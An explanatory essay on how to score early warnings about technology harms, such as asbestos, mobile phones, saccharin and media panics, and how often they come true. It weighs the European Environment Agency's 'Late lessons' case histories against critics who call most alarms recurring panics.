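# How often early warnings about technology harms come true, and after what delay

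## What counts as a warning, a harm and a delay

An early warning is a public claim that a technology will cause a harm, or is already causing one, made before anyone has established that harm. A warning shot, by contrast, is an event, such as an accident, that reveals a danger before its worst form arrives. Scientists, doctors, journalists, campaigners and bereaved relatives have issued early warnings about asbestos, new drugs, food additives, television, mobile phones, social media, drones and artificial intelligence. Some were right and some were wrong, and people who study the record disagree about the proportions. They disagree partly about facts, but a good deal of the disagreement comes from scoring the same warnings by different rules.

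### A warning that is hard to score

In 1993 David Reynard said on the American talk show *Larry King Live* that a cellular phone had caused the cancer that killed his wife. A magazine column that June, Reason's *Science* (1993), compared this to the way people in an earlier age blamed black cats and witchcraft. More than thirty years later, the question is still not quite settled. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified the radio waves from phones as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" in 2011. A more recent systematic review, which *Trends in the incidence of brain cancer* summarises, found with moderate certainty that phone use likely does not raise the risk of the main brain tumours. Ziegler, Lagorio and colleagues (2026), in *Near-field and far-field exposures to radiofrequency electromagnetic fields and cancer risks*, cite a dozen earlier meta-analyses whose conclusions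 ranged from a possible increase among long-term users to no effect at all, and they are now conducting a review of the reviews. In September HHS (2026), the US health department, asked experts and the public for evidence.

Whether Reynard was right depends on what he is taken to have claimed. A warning has five parts: a technology, a mechanism, a set of victims, a scale and a date. In this case most of them have changed. Digital phones replaced analogue ones, and Hansen and Tickner pointed out in a 2013 survey for the European Environment Agency (EEA), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, that most research up to then had dealt with analogue phones. The proposed mechanism has changed too. The obvious reading of the claim is that radio waves start a tumour. In *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies*, Kundi and Hutter (2026) still argue for an effect but reject that mechanism,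 because brain tumours take around 30 years to develop and virtually every patient in the studies must therefore already have had a hidden tumour when they first used a mobile phone. They propose instead that phone use makes an existing tumour grow faster.

Hansen and Tickner knew of no completed study of phone risks in children. A later one, MOBI-Kids, compared 899 patients aged 10 to 24 with 1,910 controls across 14 countries and found no higher tumour risk with heavier phone use, although *A review of potential health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure* cautions that faulty recall and confounding leave room for a small increase. Almost everyone now uses a phone, so even a slight added risk would produce enough extra tumours for cancer registries to detect. A warning that gives no date for the harm, like Reynard's, cannot be proved false by waiting.

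There are two warnings here. The first, that ordinary phone use starts brain tumours within ten years in numbers that matter, is by now a false alarm. The second, that decades of use slightly hasten some tumours, remains undecided, though the evidence leans against it. Anyone who wants to vindicate or mock Reynard will score whichever warning suits that aim.

### Five verdicts

A warning *came true* if the predicted harm occurred at a scale that matters, through roughly the predicted mechanism. A clear example is the warning that CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur treats this warning as a matter of broad scientific agreement.

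A warning *came true in another form* if the technology did serious harm by a different route or to different people. In Hansen and Tickner's example, a critic who finds the link between second-hand smoke and breast cancer unproven can call the alarm unfounded, while ignoring documented evidence that the same smoke causes other cancers. Such warnings count as successes only under a lenient definition, so a careful author reports them separately.

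A harm was *averted* if it would have occurred had people not acted on the warning. In the 1970s American scientists and officials worried about nitrites, the preservatives in bacon, because they react in the body to form carcinogens called nitrosamines. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of detectable nitrosamines. Critics later listed the episode among the great unfounded scares, but Hansen and Tickner regard it as smart management. An averted harm and a false alarm look alike afterwards because the harm occurs in neither case. Telling them apart requires evidence about the mechanism or about places that did not act.

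A warning is a *false alarm* if good evidence now shows that the harm does not exist or is negligible. Lack of proof of harm is not enough. Hansen and Tickner require "high confidence", which starts at 67% on the scale they borrow from climate science. The warning about saccharin meets their test. In 1977 the United States decided to require a label on the sweetener in the belief that it caused cancer in humans, but later evidence did not support this. A warning is *undecided* if the evidence does not yet support either verdict.

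The result can depend on how strictly an author applies these definitions. Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had put forward as needless regulation and accepted only four. They judged about a third to be real risks and another third to be undecided. They also excluded the alleged link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, because their definition covers only alarms that led to regulation and no government had restricted the vaccine. Large studies have failed to find the link, so the claim of harm was still a false alarm. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had already argued that the underlying study's criteria labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". Four out of 88 is therefore an answer to a narrow question about regulation, not the rate at which warnings fail.

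### Three delays

Delay also has more than one meaning. It starts with the first warning and can end at the first harm, when the technology first injures someone; at accepted proof, when the relevant expert bodies agree that the technology is the cause; or at an effective response, when some measure reduces the damage.

Suppose a doctor warns about an industrial dust in 1950. Workers begin to fall ill in 1955, expert bodies accept the connection in 1975, and governments impose an effective ban in 1990. The delays from the warning to harm, proof and an effective ban are 5, 25 and 40 years. A writer who reports that "the harm took 40 years to appear" has confused the delay to the ban with the delay to harm, and readers will conclude that they have decades to act when they have five years. An official who decides in 1970 that the dust must be safe, because twenty years have passed without proof,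 has confused the delay to proof with the delay to harm.

With slow diseases, the two can be very far apart. Most of the mobile phone reviews that Hansen and Tickner consulted found that less than ten years of use was probably not hazardous, but many still advised caution about longer use because a chronic disease may take more than ten years to appear. The delay to first harm can be negative, since the first victims may have fallen ill before anyone gave a warning. In averted cases, the response comes before most or all of the harm. For undecided warnings, we know only that the delay is at least the warning's present age, so they need statistical methods designed for open cases.

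An author can also exaggerate all three delays by measuring them from an obscure remark made decades before the first specific, public warning. This makes the authorities look more negligent than they were.

### Counting warnings and counting harms

Weather forecasters have long scored warnings against events. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) sets out the standard table, which has two rows (warning or no warning) and two columns (event or no event). The table below applies this layout to technologies, using invented figures.

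| | Harm occurred | No harm occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone warned | 20 (hits) | 20 (false alarms) | 40 |
| Nobody warned | 30 (missed harms) | unknown (all clear) | unknown |
| Total | 50 | unknown | unknown |

The top row of the table shows that 20 of the 40 warnings came true, or 50%. A listener can use this share to judge how much to believe a new warning. The left-hand column shows that someone had warned of 20 of the 50 harms, or 40%, which indicates how often harm will catch a society unprepared.

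In real data the two figures can be much further apart. Lim and colleagues report that American forecasters warn of about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes, yet about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms. A warning counts as a false alarm even if a tornado occurs outside the warned area or period, though some residents in an earlier survey called such a case a near miss.

The bottom right-hand cell, which counts cases with no warning and no harm, can make forecasts look better than they are. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley issued tornado forecasts for eighteen regions of the United States and claimed an accuracy above 95%. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, an Australian teaching page, reproduces the figures. Finley predicted a tornado 100 times, was right 28 times, and missed another 23 tornadoes. He was still right 96.6% of the time overall, because on 2,680 occasions he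 predicted no tornado and none came. A critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%.

Glahn (2005) observes that nobody knows the size of that cell for modern tornado warnings, because nobody can count the separate times a forecaster decided not to warn. The problem is worse for technology, because no one can list all the inventions that drew no warning and hurt no one. Any figure for the overall "accuracy" of technology warnings would rest on a made-up number, so only measures that leave the cell out, such as the two shares above, are meaningful.

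Neither share is enough on its own to judge a record of warnings. Someone who warns against every new product will have warned of every harm. *Recognition Patterns of Business Analysts*, a study of economic forecasters, similarly argues that forecasters deserve less credit if they catch turning points in the business cycle only because they do not care how often they raise false alarms. When serious harm is rare, most warnings can be false even if the people who give them are careful. *The False Alarm Conundrum* gives the example of a smartwatch that checks for an irregular heartbeat. Among 1,000 younger wearers, about 2 have the condition, and the watch finds both. If it wrongly flags just 1% of the rest, it produces about 10 false alarms, so about 10 of its 12 alarms are false.

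The table also has no category for averted harms or undecided cases, two of the five verdicts. Suppose that, of the 20 warnings entered as false alarms, 5 were averted harms and 5 are undecided. The share that came true is 20 out of 40, or 50%. Excluding the undecided cases raises it to 57%, and also counting the averted harms as correct warnings raises it to 71%. A percentage is close to useless without its scoring rule, because the same warnings can produce all three figures.

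A missed event in this table is also called a "false negative", a term with two meanings in the literature. Forecasters use it for an event that nobody predicted. Hansen and Tickner use it for cases in which early warnings existed but no one took preventive action. A forecaster would count those cases as hits, because someone predicted the harm.

### How the choice of cases fixes the answer

These calculations assume a fair list of warnings, but the way cases are selected can determine the result. If an author starts with disasters and searches backwards for people who foresaw them, every warning found will have come true. According to Hansen and Tickner, all the case studies in the first volume of the EEA's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) were harms that someone had warned of in vain. Its editors invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.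 The invitation was fair, but it did not make the case studies a sample of warnings.

A list of scares has the opposite bias. *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, from the American Council on Science and Health, a US advocacy group, includes only alarms that the group considers baseless or overblown, so the share that came true is close to zero by design. Popular memory is biased in the same direction. Parents in the 1960s who ordered their children away from the television now sound comical, but the new colour sets of the period turned out to give off radiation, according to Bunk, a history site.

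Selection also undermines the search for hallmarks, the features that might distinguish a true warning at the time. Even if scientists had warned of nine out of ten disasters, we would have no reason to trust their warnings until we checked how often they had also warned of disasters that never happened. A list of disasters does not include those cases.

The remedy is to choose the warnings before judging whether they came true. Mazur did this by using public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had already collected in a 1977 book. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in Resources, Mazur deliberately used old cases because time and deeper knowledge had changed the judgment on many of them. The list is still selective, because a warning that stayed in a technical journal and never became a public controversy had little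 chance of being included.

There are three competing views of how often early warnings come true. Hansen and Tickner argue that early warnings are usually right and that governments heed them too late, which is also the view in the EEA volumes as a whole. ACSH and like-minded critics argue that most alarms about technology are panics that the evidence doesn't yet support. Mazur argues that the record is mixed, and that with a fixed list of warnings and enough patience, one can count how many came true.

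## The case that early warnings are usually right and heeded too late

The European Environment Agency, which supplies environmental information to the European Union and its member states, makes this case in two volumes of case histories. *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001) covers fourteen hazards: overfishing, radiation, benzene, asbestos, PCBs (industrial chemicals), CFCs, the hormone drug DES, antibiotics and hormones that farmers gave livestock to speed growth, sulphur dioxide, the petrol additive MTBE, pollution of the Great Lakes, the ship-paint ingredient TBT, and mad cow disease (BSE). The histories begin in 1896, with the first reports of radiation injuries. The editors use them to argue for the precautionary principle, the rule that a government may act against a serious or irreversible threat before it has strong proof of harm.

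### Fourteen hazards, then twenty more

In the introduction to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, the editors say they chose well-known hazards whose effects scientists now understand well enough to judge how governments dealt with them. They asked each author when the first credible scientific warning appeared, what the authorities did about it, what their action or inaction cost, and what others could learn. Many of the authors had taken part in the events. Joe Farman, who discovered the hole in the ozone layer, wrote the chapter on CFCs, and two Greenpeace scientists co-wrote the one on TBT. The editors disclose this involvement, which gives the chapters inside knowledge but also means that they were often written by people who had argued for action.

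The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* puts the gap between identifying a problem and acting effectively on it at many years or decades, and in some cases over a century. Researchers had shown by 1897 that benzene poisons the bone marrow, and in 1899 doctors described the first cases of a skin disease that PCBs cause. Governments made little progress in restricting either until the 1960s and 1970s. National interest could also delay action. Norway accepted the evidence on the damage from sulphur emissions in 1976, but Britain, whose own emissions were at issue, did not acknowledge the causal link until 1985.

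Harremoës and colleagues blame much of the delay on misplaced certainty that no harm existed, and BSE is their clearest example. The disease was identified in British cattle in 1986. The government at first relied on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves. Researchers began to check this only in 1989, and eventually found that cows did. Experiments on whether cattle could catch scrapie, the related sheep disease, did not start until 1996. Nobody surveyed how many infected but healthy-looking animals were entering the food supply. Throughout, ministers cited the absence of evidence, although nobody was looking for it. An expert committee thought in 1988 that science might justify keeping all cattle brains out of human food, but did not consider a ban politically feasible.

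Some of the fourteen cases fit the pattern less well because for years nobody warned of some or all of the harm. Before 1974 nobody had warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and the harm that DES did to the children of women who took it came as a complete surprise. Even with asbestos, the factory inspector who warned about its sharp dust in 1898 could not have been thinking of mesothelioma, a cancer nobody linked to asbestos until decades later. Better monitoring might have caught these harms sooner.

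The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added cases including leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, beryllium, vinyl chloride and the pesticide DBCP. The editorial team chose the topics with an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. The editors concluded from nine chapters on health hazards that there had been more than enough evidence to act much earlier.

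In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee, who originated the project, reviews both volumes and finds precautionary action in only five of 34 case studies, including the European ban on hormones in cattle feed and the French ban on the insecticide Gaucho. In three more cases (DES, vinyl chloride and DBCP), the authorities moved quite quickly, but only after people had been hurt. Between four and seven cases of a very rare cancer, or of reduced sperm counts, were enough to prompt action. The cancer cases stood out because the disease was so rare; the same number of extra cases of a common cancer would have gone unnoticed.

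### Why harms might be easier to miss than to imagine

The EEA argues that science and government are both more likely to miss a real harm than to raise a false alarm, so its argument does not depend on the people who give warnings being unusually wise. Another paper from the same debate, also titled *Late lessons from early warnings*, attributes this bias to the methods of the health and environmental sciences and to short-term economic and political interests.

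Gee's account of the scientific part starts with Austin Bradford Hill, the British statistician who in 1965 listed nine features of evidence that help show that one thing causes another, including agreement between studies and a risk that rises with the dose. Gee points out that the presence of these features is stronger evidence for a cause than their absence is against one. Studies may disagree even when the cause is real, for example, because most diseases have several causes and people differ in how vulnerable they are. Most studies of lead explain at most 30–40% of the variation in the effects linked to it, and some explain far less, though lead is known to be poisonous. A committee that treats every missing feature as evidence of safety will clear some dangerous substances.

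How long officials wait to act also depends on the standard of proof they require. On a scale of strength of evidence, Gee places statistical significance, the usual test for a scientific finding, at 90–99% and the "balance of probabilities" that decides many civil lawsuits at 33–65%. An official who waits for the scientific standard may therefore do nothing for years after the evidence would have satisfied a civil court.

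Little money goes into looking for harm. Gee reports that over about two decades the European Union spent only about 3% of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on studying their possible hazards. For much of the twentieth century, the leaded petrol industry controlled nearly all the research on its product.

Officials have their own reasons to hesitate. Prevention imposes visible costs soon, usually on firms that can object, whereas inaction does its harm later, to people who may not yet know they are victims. Hansen and Tickner add that an agency that acknowledges a hazard invites demands to act, and perhaps a lawsuit from the affected industry.

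All this makes it plausible that governments miss many real harms, but it doesn't show that most warnings are true, because research also produces false alarms. Patients who look for the cause of an illness remember some events better than others, and a researcher who tests enough possible links will find a few by chance. The 1998 paper that raised the alarm about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism described twelve children and relied on what parents or doctors recalled about the timing of the first signs.

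### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics were not persuaded by the disasters collected in the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume. A hostile review, Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales* (2002), called the precautionary principle "the cowardice of a pampered society". The editors had themselves noticed the lack of counter-examples and asked industry for some. They were referred to ACSH's list of about 25 unfounded scares and offered to print the strongest half dozen, but the people who had recommended the list did not think the cases were robust enough. That left a few untested candidates, including the "millennium bug" and the ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea. The editors also concede at the end of the volume that too much precaution can be harmful because society loses innovations and lines of research.

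For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares", "over-regulation" and "false alarms", followed up cross-references, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that someone had called needless regulation, mostly from a few books by critics of regulation and from Mazur's study of old controversies. Hansen and Tickner updated the work for the 2013 volume.

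Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if a government had acted and there was high confidence that the risk did not exist. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels counted as action, but commissioning more research did not. To judge the evidence, they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), then at national reviews, and at individual studies only if neither was available. If expert bodies disagreed, Hansen and Tickner tended to reject the claim of a false positive.

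Their case list gives the following totals.

| Verdict | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | There was a hazard, and people or nature were exposed to it | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | The evidence was uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | Someone raised an alarm but no government acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
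| Too narrow a definition of risk | The critic ignored other harms from the same source | 7 | Hair dyes and certain cancers |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | A government acted and the risk did not exist | 4 | Saccharin |
| Total | | 88 | |

Saccharin does cause bladder cancer in rats, but by a mechanism that appears not to operate in humans. The second case was food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill germs and insects. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. A WHO review in 1981 found irradiated food safe at the doses it considered. The third case was the American mass vaccination of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The last was Southern corn leaf blight. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture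 expected the disease to ruin much of the harvest, so it had farmers plant extra corn. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed.

Hansen and Tickner found few parallels between the four cases. They thought that officials could hardly have known at the time that any of these risks was not real, with the partial exception of irradiation. They conclude that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them is no reason to avoid warranted precautions.

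### What four out of 88 can support

Only 28 of the 88 warnings, or 32%, were about real risks, so it would be wrong to conclude that 84 of them, or 95%, were right.

The share that came true depends on how the other categories are counted. If the four false positives are the only failures, 28 of 32 settled warnings were right, or 88%. But whether a government acted has no bearing on whether a warning was true. If all eleven unregulated alarms were also false, the share falls to 28 of 43, or 65%. That is probably too low, because the eleven include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Adding the 32 undecided cases to those 43 gives a share between 37%, if all 32 prove false, and 80%, if all prove true. These figures leave out the 13 cases of trade-offs and narrow definitions, which are not clearly true or false.

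Hansen and Tickner's criteria also make it easier to classify a risk as real than as a false positive. They call a risk real if there is a hazard and someone is exposed to it, however small the risk, so benzene in Perrier mineral water qualifies. To call a warning a false positive, they require high confidence that there is no harm, which scientists seldom reach. They note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Under these rules, many false alarms will remain undecided indefinitely.

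Individual verdicts are also open to dispute. Hansen and Tickner list BSE and its human form as undecided, although the 2001 volume treats BSE as an established hazard. They also list the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally regard it as safe. They accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Only saccharin and irradiation count as false alarms about a technology, because swine flu and corn blight are natural diseases.

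The review is much stronger as a test of the critics. Their lists of scares included the destruction of the ozone layer, PCBs, global warming, and the diet drug combination fen-phen, which damages heart valves. Hansen and Tickner cite ACSH's list for 28 of the cases. They accept two of those as false positives and class six as real risks, so readers have good reason to check each item in a confident list of debunked scares.

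Hansen and Tickner suggest that some of these errors were deliberate. They cite leaked documents showing that companies recruited scientists, media experts and politicians to cast doubt on any evidence against their products, whether or not the risk was real. Gee finds the same tactic in the histories of tobacco, lead, asbestos, beryllium, benzene and climate change. The charge is well supported for those industries. But Hansen and Tickner do not trace which of the 88 claims began this way, and a critic may dismiss a real risk by honest mistake. We also can't infer how many other warnings were true from the fact that companies manufactured doubt about some true ones.

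### Mobile phones as a forward test

The European Environment Agency's 2013 volume also covered warnings whose outcome nobody yet knew, which make a fairer test than a list of past disasters. In her preface, Jacqueline McGlade, then the agency's director, distinguished the accepted tragedies from cases of "potential yet contested harm", such as nanotechnology, genetically modified products and mobile phones. Lennart Hardell, Michael Carlberg and Gee wrote a chapter on phones and brain tumours, subtitled "early warnings, early actions?"

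Some respectable evidence supported the warning at that time. Hansen and Tickner cite pooled data from the Nordic countries and Britain that linked at least ten years of phone use to a higher risk of glioma, a type of brain tumour, on the side of the head where people held the phone. Most of the published results from Interphone, a study in 13 countries, showed no association. Its overall report found suggestions of a higher glioma risk among the heaviest users, but the researchers said that bias and error prevented them from concluding that phones were the cause. Gee recalls that on the same day in May 2010 the BBC reported no proof of a cancer risk, while *The Telegraph* told readers that half an hour of use a day increased it.

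The results of the systematic review and the 14-country study of young patients have since counted against the warning. Whether decades of use have a slight effect is still undecided, but the broader claim about ordinary use was a false alarm. One case is not enough to estimate a rate, but it shows that a warning can prove wrong even when experienced authors single it out as a possible next late lesson, and that some of the warnings in the 32 undecided cases may too.

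Gee could reply that a false alarm does not make precaution a mistake. He follows Bradford Hill, who thought that slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since little would be lost if the suspicion proved wrong, but that only very strong evidence could justify making people give up cigarettes. By that reasoning, advice to use a headset was sensible in 2013 even if phones were probably harmless. This is a good argument for precautions with little downside, but it holds equally well if most warnings are false. A government that follows Bradford Hill's rule should expect to act on many warnings that prove false.

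## The case that most alarms about technology are recurring panics

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of several hundred children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and cinema crime dramas, and she likened many of them to chronic alcoholics. She reported that the children who consumed the most were more nervous and fearful and had more trouble eating and sleeping. Hardly anyone worries about radio today. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) points out that many parents would now be delighted if their children swapped their phones for radio plays.

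Preston's study is typical of the evidence for the view that most alarms about technology are panics, in which public fear goes beyond what the evidence supports. People who hold this view cite many past examples and offer an explanation of why the alarms recur. They also argue against the precautionary principle on the grounds that people usually adapt to a new technology, so a government that acts early may forbid something useful to prevent a harm that never comes.

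### The same fears about each new medium

Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1935 the director of the Child Study Association of America complained that no lock could keep radio out of the home. But she noticed that parents had felt just as helpless about the cinema, the car, the telephone, the sensational press, comic strips and cheap paperbacks. Orben traces the pattern to ancient Greece, where philosophers worried that writing might damage society. In the eighteenth century critics feared that novels would cause "reading addiction" and immoral behaviour.

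Larry Magid's *They Built What?!* (2024) collects many more cases. Magid, an American technology journalist who has advised on internet safety since the 1990s, wrote the book partly in response to doomsday predictions about generative AI. In 1474 a group of scribes petitioned Genoa to outlaw the printing press. In the nineteenth century people feared that fast trains would drive passengers mad and that telephones would deafen their users. In 1858 *The New York Times* worried that the telegraph was spoiling written English by encouraging abbreviations. Some of these predictions clearly failed. Trains did not cause an epidemic of madness. The sociologist Claude Fischer studied telephone use in three Californian communities and found that it had strengthened people's ties with others both near and far.

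Hopes about new technology recur as well as fears. *Children and computers* (2000) describes how promoters of film, radio and television each promised educational benefits, while opponents warned of commercial, sexual and violent content. Two writers predicted in 1858 that the telegraph would end old hostilities between nations. People seem to be generally bad at foreseeing the effects of new media, sometimes too hopeful and sometimes too gloomy.

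### From alarm to research and back again

Orben explains the repetition as a four-stage cycle. She names it after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push a boulder up a hill forever.

In the first stage, a new medium takes up more and more of children's time, and adults begin to worry. Many believe that technology changes society on its own. In one survey Orben cites, 53% of policymakers agreed that it is an autonomous force nobody can stop. People also connect the medium with a problem already in the news, such as youth crime. Editors, politicians and religious leaders speak out, and the worry grows into what the sociologist Stanley Cohen called a moral panic, a rapid rise in concern about a supposed threat to society's values.

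Politicians then take up the cause, because it lets them defend children against an industry and avoid harder subjects such as inequality. They turn to scientists for a solution. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comic books contributed to many children's maladjustment, and his work helped bring about laws restricting comics. Adolescent aggression remained a serious problem, which counts against the idea that comics were its main cause but doesn't rule out a small effect.

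In the third stage, researchers start almost from nothing with each new medium because they have no shared theory of how media affect people. They first ask whether the medium as a whole harms children in general. Only later do they ask which children and which content, and whether unhappy children simply use the medium more. This pattern recurs even though film researchers asked in 1933 how effects varied with age, gender and experience, and a radio researcher asked about age in 1941.

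Finally, the answers come too late to guide policy. Orben borrows an argument from David Collingridge, who wrote in 1980 that by the time a technology's harms are apparent, society has built so much around it that control is slow and expensive. Attention then moves to the next medium. *From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) already calls for researchers to correct the flaws of past work before the expected wave of studies on children and AI.

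On Orben's account, people stop worrying about a medium because a newer one distracts them, and evidence has little to do with it. If so, we can't tell whether a fear was true from the fact that it faded. People often conclude that faded fears were wrong, and *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a psychology preprint, puts this most boldly, claiming that once most people have adopted a technology, the early concerns turn out to be first overinflated and then inaccurate. Preston's claims about sleep and nerves look exaggerated, but Orben cites no later study that tested them, and nobody in this literature has shown that they were false.

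Orben doesn't treat the cycle as proof of safety. She expects that someone will eventually invent a seriously harmful technology, and she wants researchers to be able to spot it quickly. She considers the precautionary principle too extreme, but suggests that expert panels could recommend policies before the evidence is complete, while other researchers monitor the results and correct mistakes. Orben and Matias published *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* in 2025, and according to the University of Cambridge, they believe research now moves too slowly for governments to hold technology companies to account. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025), which Orben co-wrote, questions reviews that call concerns about social media overstated.

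### How a fear becomes an alarm

While Orben is mainly concerned with research, Adam Thierer (2013) writes about rhetoric and regulation in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*. Thierer was then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. He argues that most campaigns against information technology rely on an "appeal to fear" with three steps. The speaker describes a frightening situation, says that a certain action will cause it, and concludes that nobody should take that action. For example, a speaker might say that predators are everywhere online, that they could reach children who use social networks, and that children should therefore stay off those networks.

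Thierer tests such arguments by asking whether evidence supports the premises, whether something else could explain the harm, whether everyone would react in the same way, and whether a milder remedy would do. These are good tests, but an argument can fail them without being wrong. When he applies them to violent films and games, he describes the link with real violence as "hotly disputed", which leaves the warning undecided rather than showing it was a false alarm.

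Many appeals to fear also involve "threat inflation", which means making a danger sound larger or more urgent than a disinterested analysis would justify. Thierer finds it in four areas, and the table gives one of his examples from each.

| Area | Alarm | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Russian hackers disabled a water pump in Illinois (2011) | Investigators found that a contractor had logged in while travelling in Russia, and that the pump had failed for an unrelated reason |
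| Online safety | A study reported that 83.5% of online images were pornographic (1995) | Other researchers discredited the study within weeks, but Congress still passed a law against indecent material online |
| Privacy | Google would "read" the emails of Gmail users (2004) | About 425 million people were using Gmail by mid-2012 |
| Business | The merger of AOL and Time Warner would lead to "new totalitarianisms" (2000) | The company reported huge losses and dropped AOL from its name in 2003 |

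The examples show how quickly a bad number or a false report can spread, but they are weaker evidence that the underlying warnings were wrong. The Illinois story was a mistake about a single event, and Thierer accepts that real cyberattacks have happened and that more are likely. Gmail's popularity shows that users accepted the service, but they could still have lost privacy by using it. The 83.5% figure was worthless, yet children did come across pornography online.

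Thierer's fullest case is the alarm about sexual predators on MySpace and Facebook in 2005 and 2006. The House of Representatives passed a bill to keep social networks out of schools and libraries with 410 votes, but the Senate did not pass it. Thierer counters with a 2002 study for the US Justice Department, in which only 115 of an estimated 150,200 child abductions were the kind parents most fear, where a stranger takes the child far away. But that study appeared before the two sites became popular, and it counted abductions, while politicians also worried about sexual abuse. *Policy Recommendations for Preventing Problematic Internet Use in Schools* offers better support, reporting that online grooming is much less likely than parents believe. Campaigners therefore exaggerated how common a real danger was.

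### Why alarms spread

Thierer gives six reasons why such alarms find an audience. Adults become more pessimistic about popular culture once they have children. They remember the past as better than it was. Frightening news sells. Interest groups and companies profit from fear. During the MySpace alarm, for example, firms that sold age-verification systems pressed lawmakers to require them. Intellectuals look down on what the public enjoys. Finally, people tend to think that media influence others more than themselves, which is called the "third-person effect". This helps explain why people who want to ban pornography or violent television rarely say that such material has harmed them.

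*What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* supports part of this explanation. It found that people with personal experience of a new technology are less inclined to believe that it corrupts the young, which would help explain why each generation fears a different medium.

However, people could have these reasons to raise an alarm whether or not it was justified. Familiarity can also calm people about dangerous products, and drivers were familiar with leaded petrol. While a firm selling age checks gains from fear, the European Environment Agency's histories show that the makers of lead additives and asbestos gained from reassurance. To find out whether a warning is true, we still have to examine the harm it describes.

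### What it means to adapt

Thierer sorts responses to a risky technology into four groups: prohibition, regulation in advance, resilience and adaptation. He uses "resilience" to mean preparing people through education, labels and tools such as parental controls, and "adaptation" to mean learning from trial and error and developing new social norms. Hammers break fingers and occasionally kill people, but governments do not license them, because people learn to use them carefully. Too much protection can also do harm. Thierer cites research in which children who were hurt in a fall before age nine were less likely to fear heights as teenagers.

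His main objection to precaution is that no inventor can prove that something will never do harm, so a government that demands such proof will stop useful inventions, including some that would have removed older dangers. He makes exceptions for extreme cases such as private ownership of uranium. In later posts on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2018), he is willing to consider precaution against harm that is immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and admits there is "some degree of truth" in fears that new media distract and isolate people.

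This is a serious argument about policy, but "people adapted" can describe several different outcomes. Magid notes that aeroplanes were very dangerous at first and are now the safest form of transport. Many people died before flying became safer. In 1890 a Hawaiian newspaper warned that the "Kodak fiend" would photograph people without their knowledge. That came true, and most people have learned to live with it. Magid also thinks industrial machinery eventually created far more jobs than it destroyed, but that some displaced workers never found suitable work.

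Sometimes an alarm passes because people acted on it. Before January 2000, people feared that computers would fail because they stored years as two digits. Magid believes that most would only have shown the wrong date, but he also says engineers had repaired the vast majority of systems in time, perhaps because of the publicity. The episode may therefore have been an averted harm rather than a panic.

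### A safety adviser checks his own record

Unusually, Magid examines his own warnings as well as other people's. In 1993 he wrote *Child Safety on the Information Highway*, a booklet that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children published the following year. He recalls that the centre distributed millions of copies and that the booklet became the basis of much internet safety advice in the 1990s. In 2024 he said that it concentrated on risks that proved rare and missed others that mattered more. He said that none of his early work covered cyberbullying, uncivil behaviour, mental health or obsessive use.

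He may be slightly too hard on himself. The copy of the booklet reposted by the City of Olean (2022) lists inappropriate material, physical molestation and harassment among the risks. It describes adults using online services to arrange meetings with children in "a few cases", so it did not claim that the danger was common. Exposure to inappropriate material was not rare. According to *Policy Recommendations for Preventing Problematic Internet Use in Schools*, teenagers say that pornography, violent content and aggressive messages affect them more.

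Magid's failure to mention compulsive use is harder to excuse, since Preston had warned of it among radio listeners in 1941. In all, Magid warned of a danger that was real but rare and at least one that was common, and he missed others. This record is more mixed than the word "panic" suggests. Concentrating on the most frightening danger also had a drawback, because parents watching for strangers had less reason to watch for harm from classmates or from the hours their children spent online.

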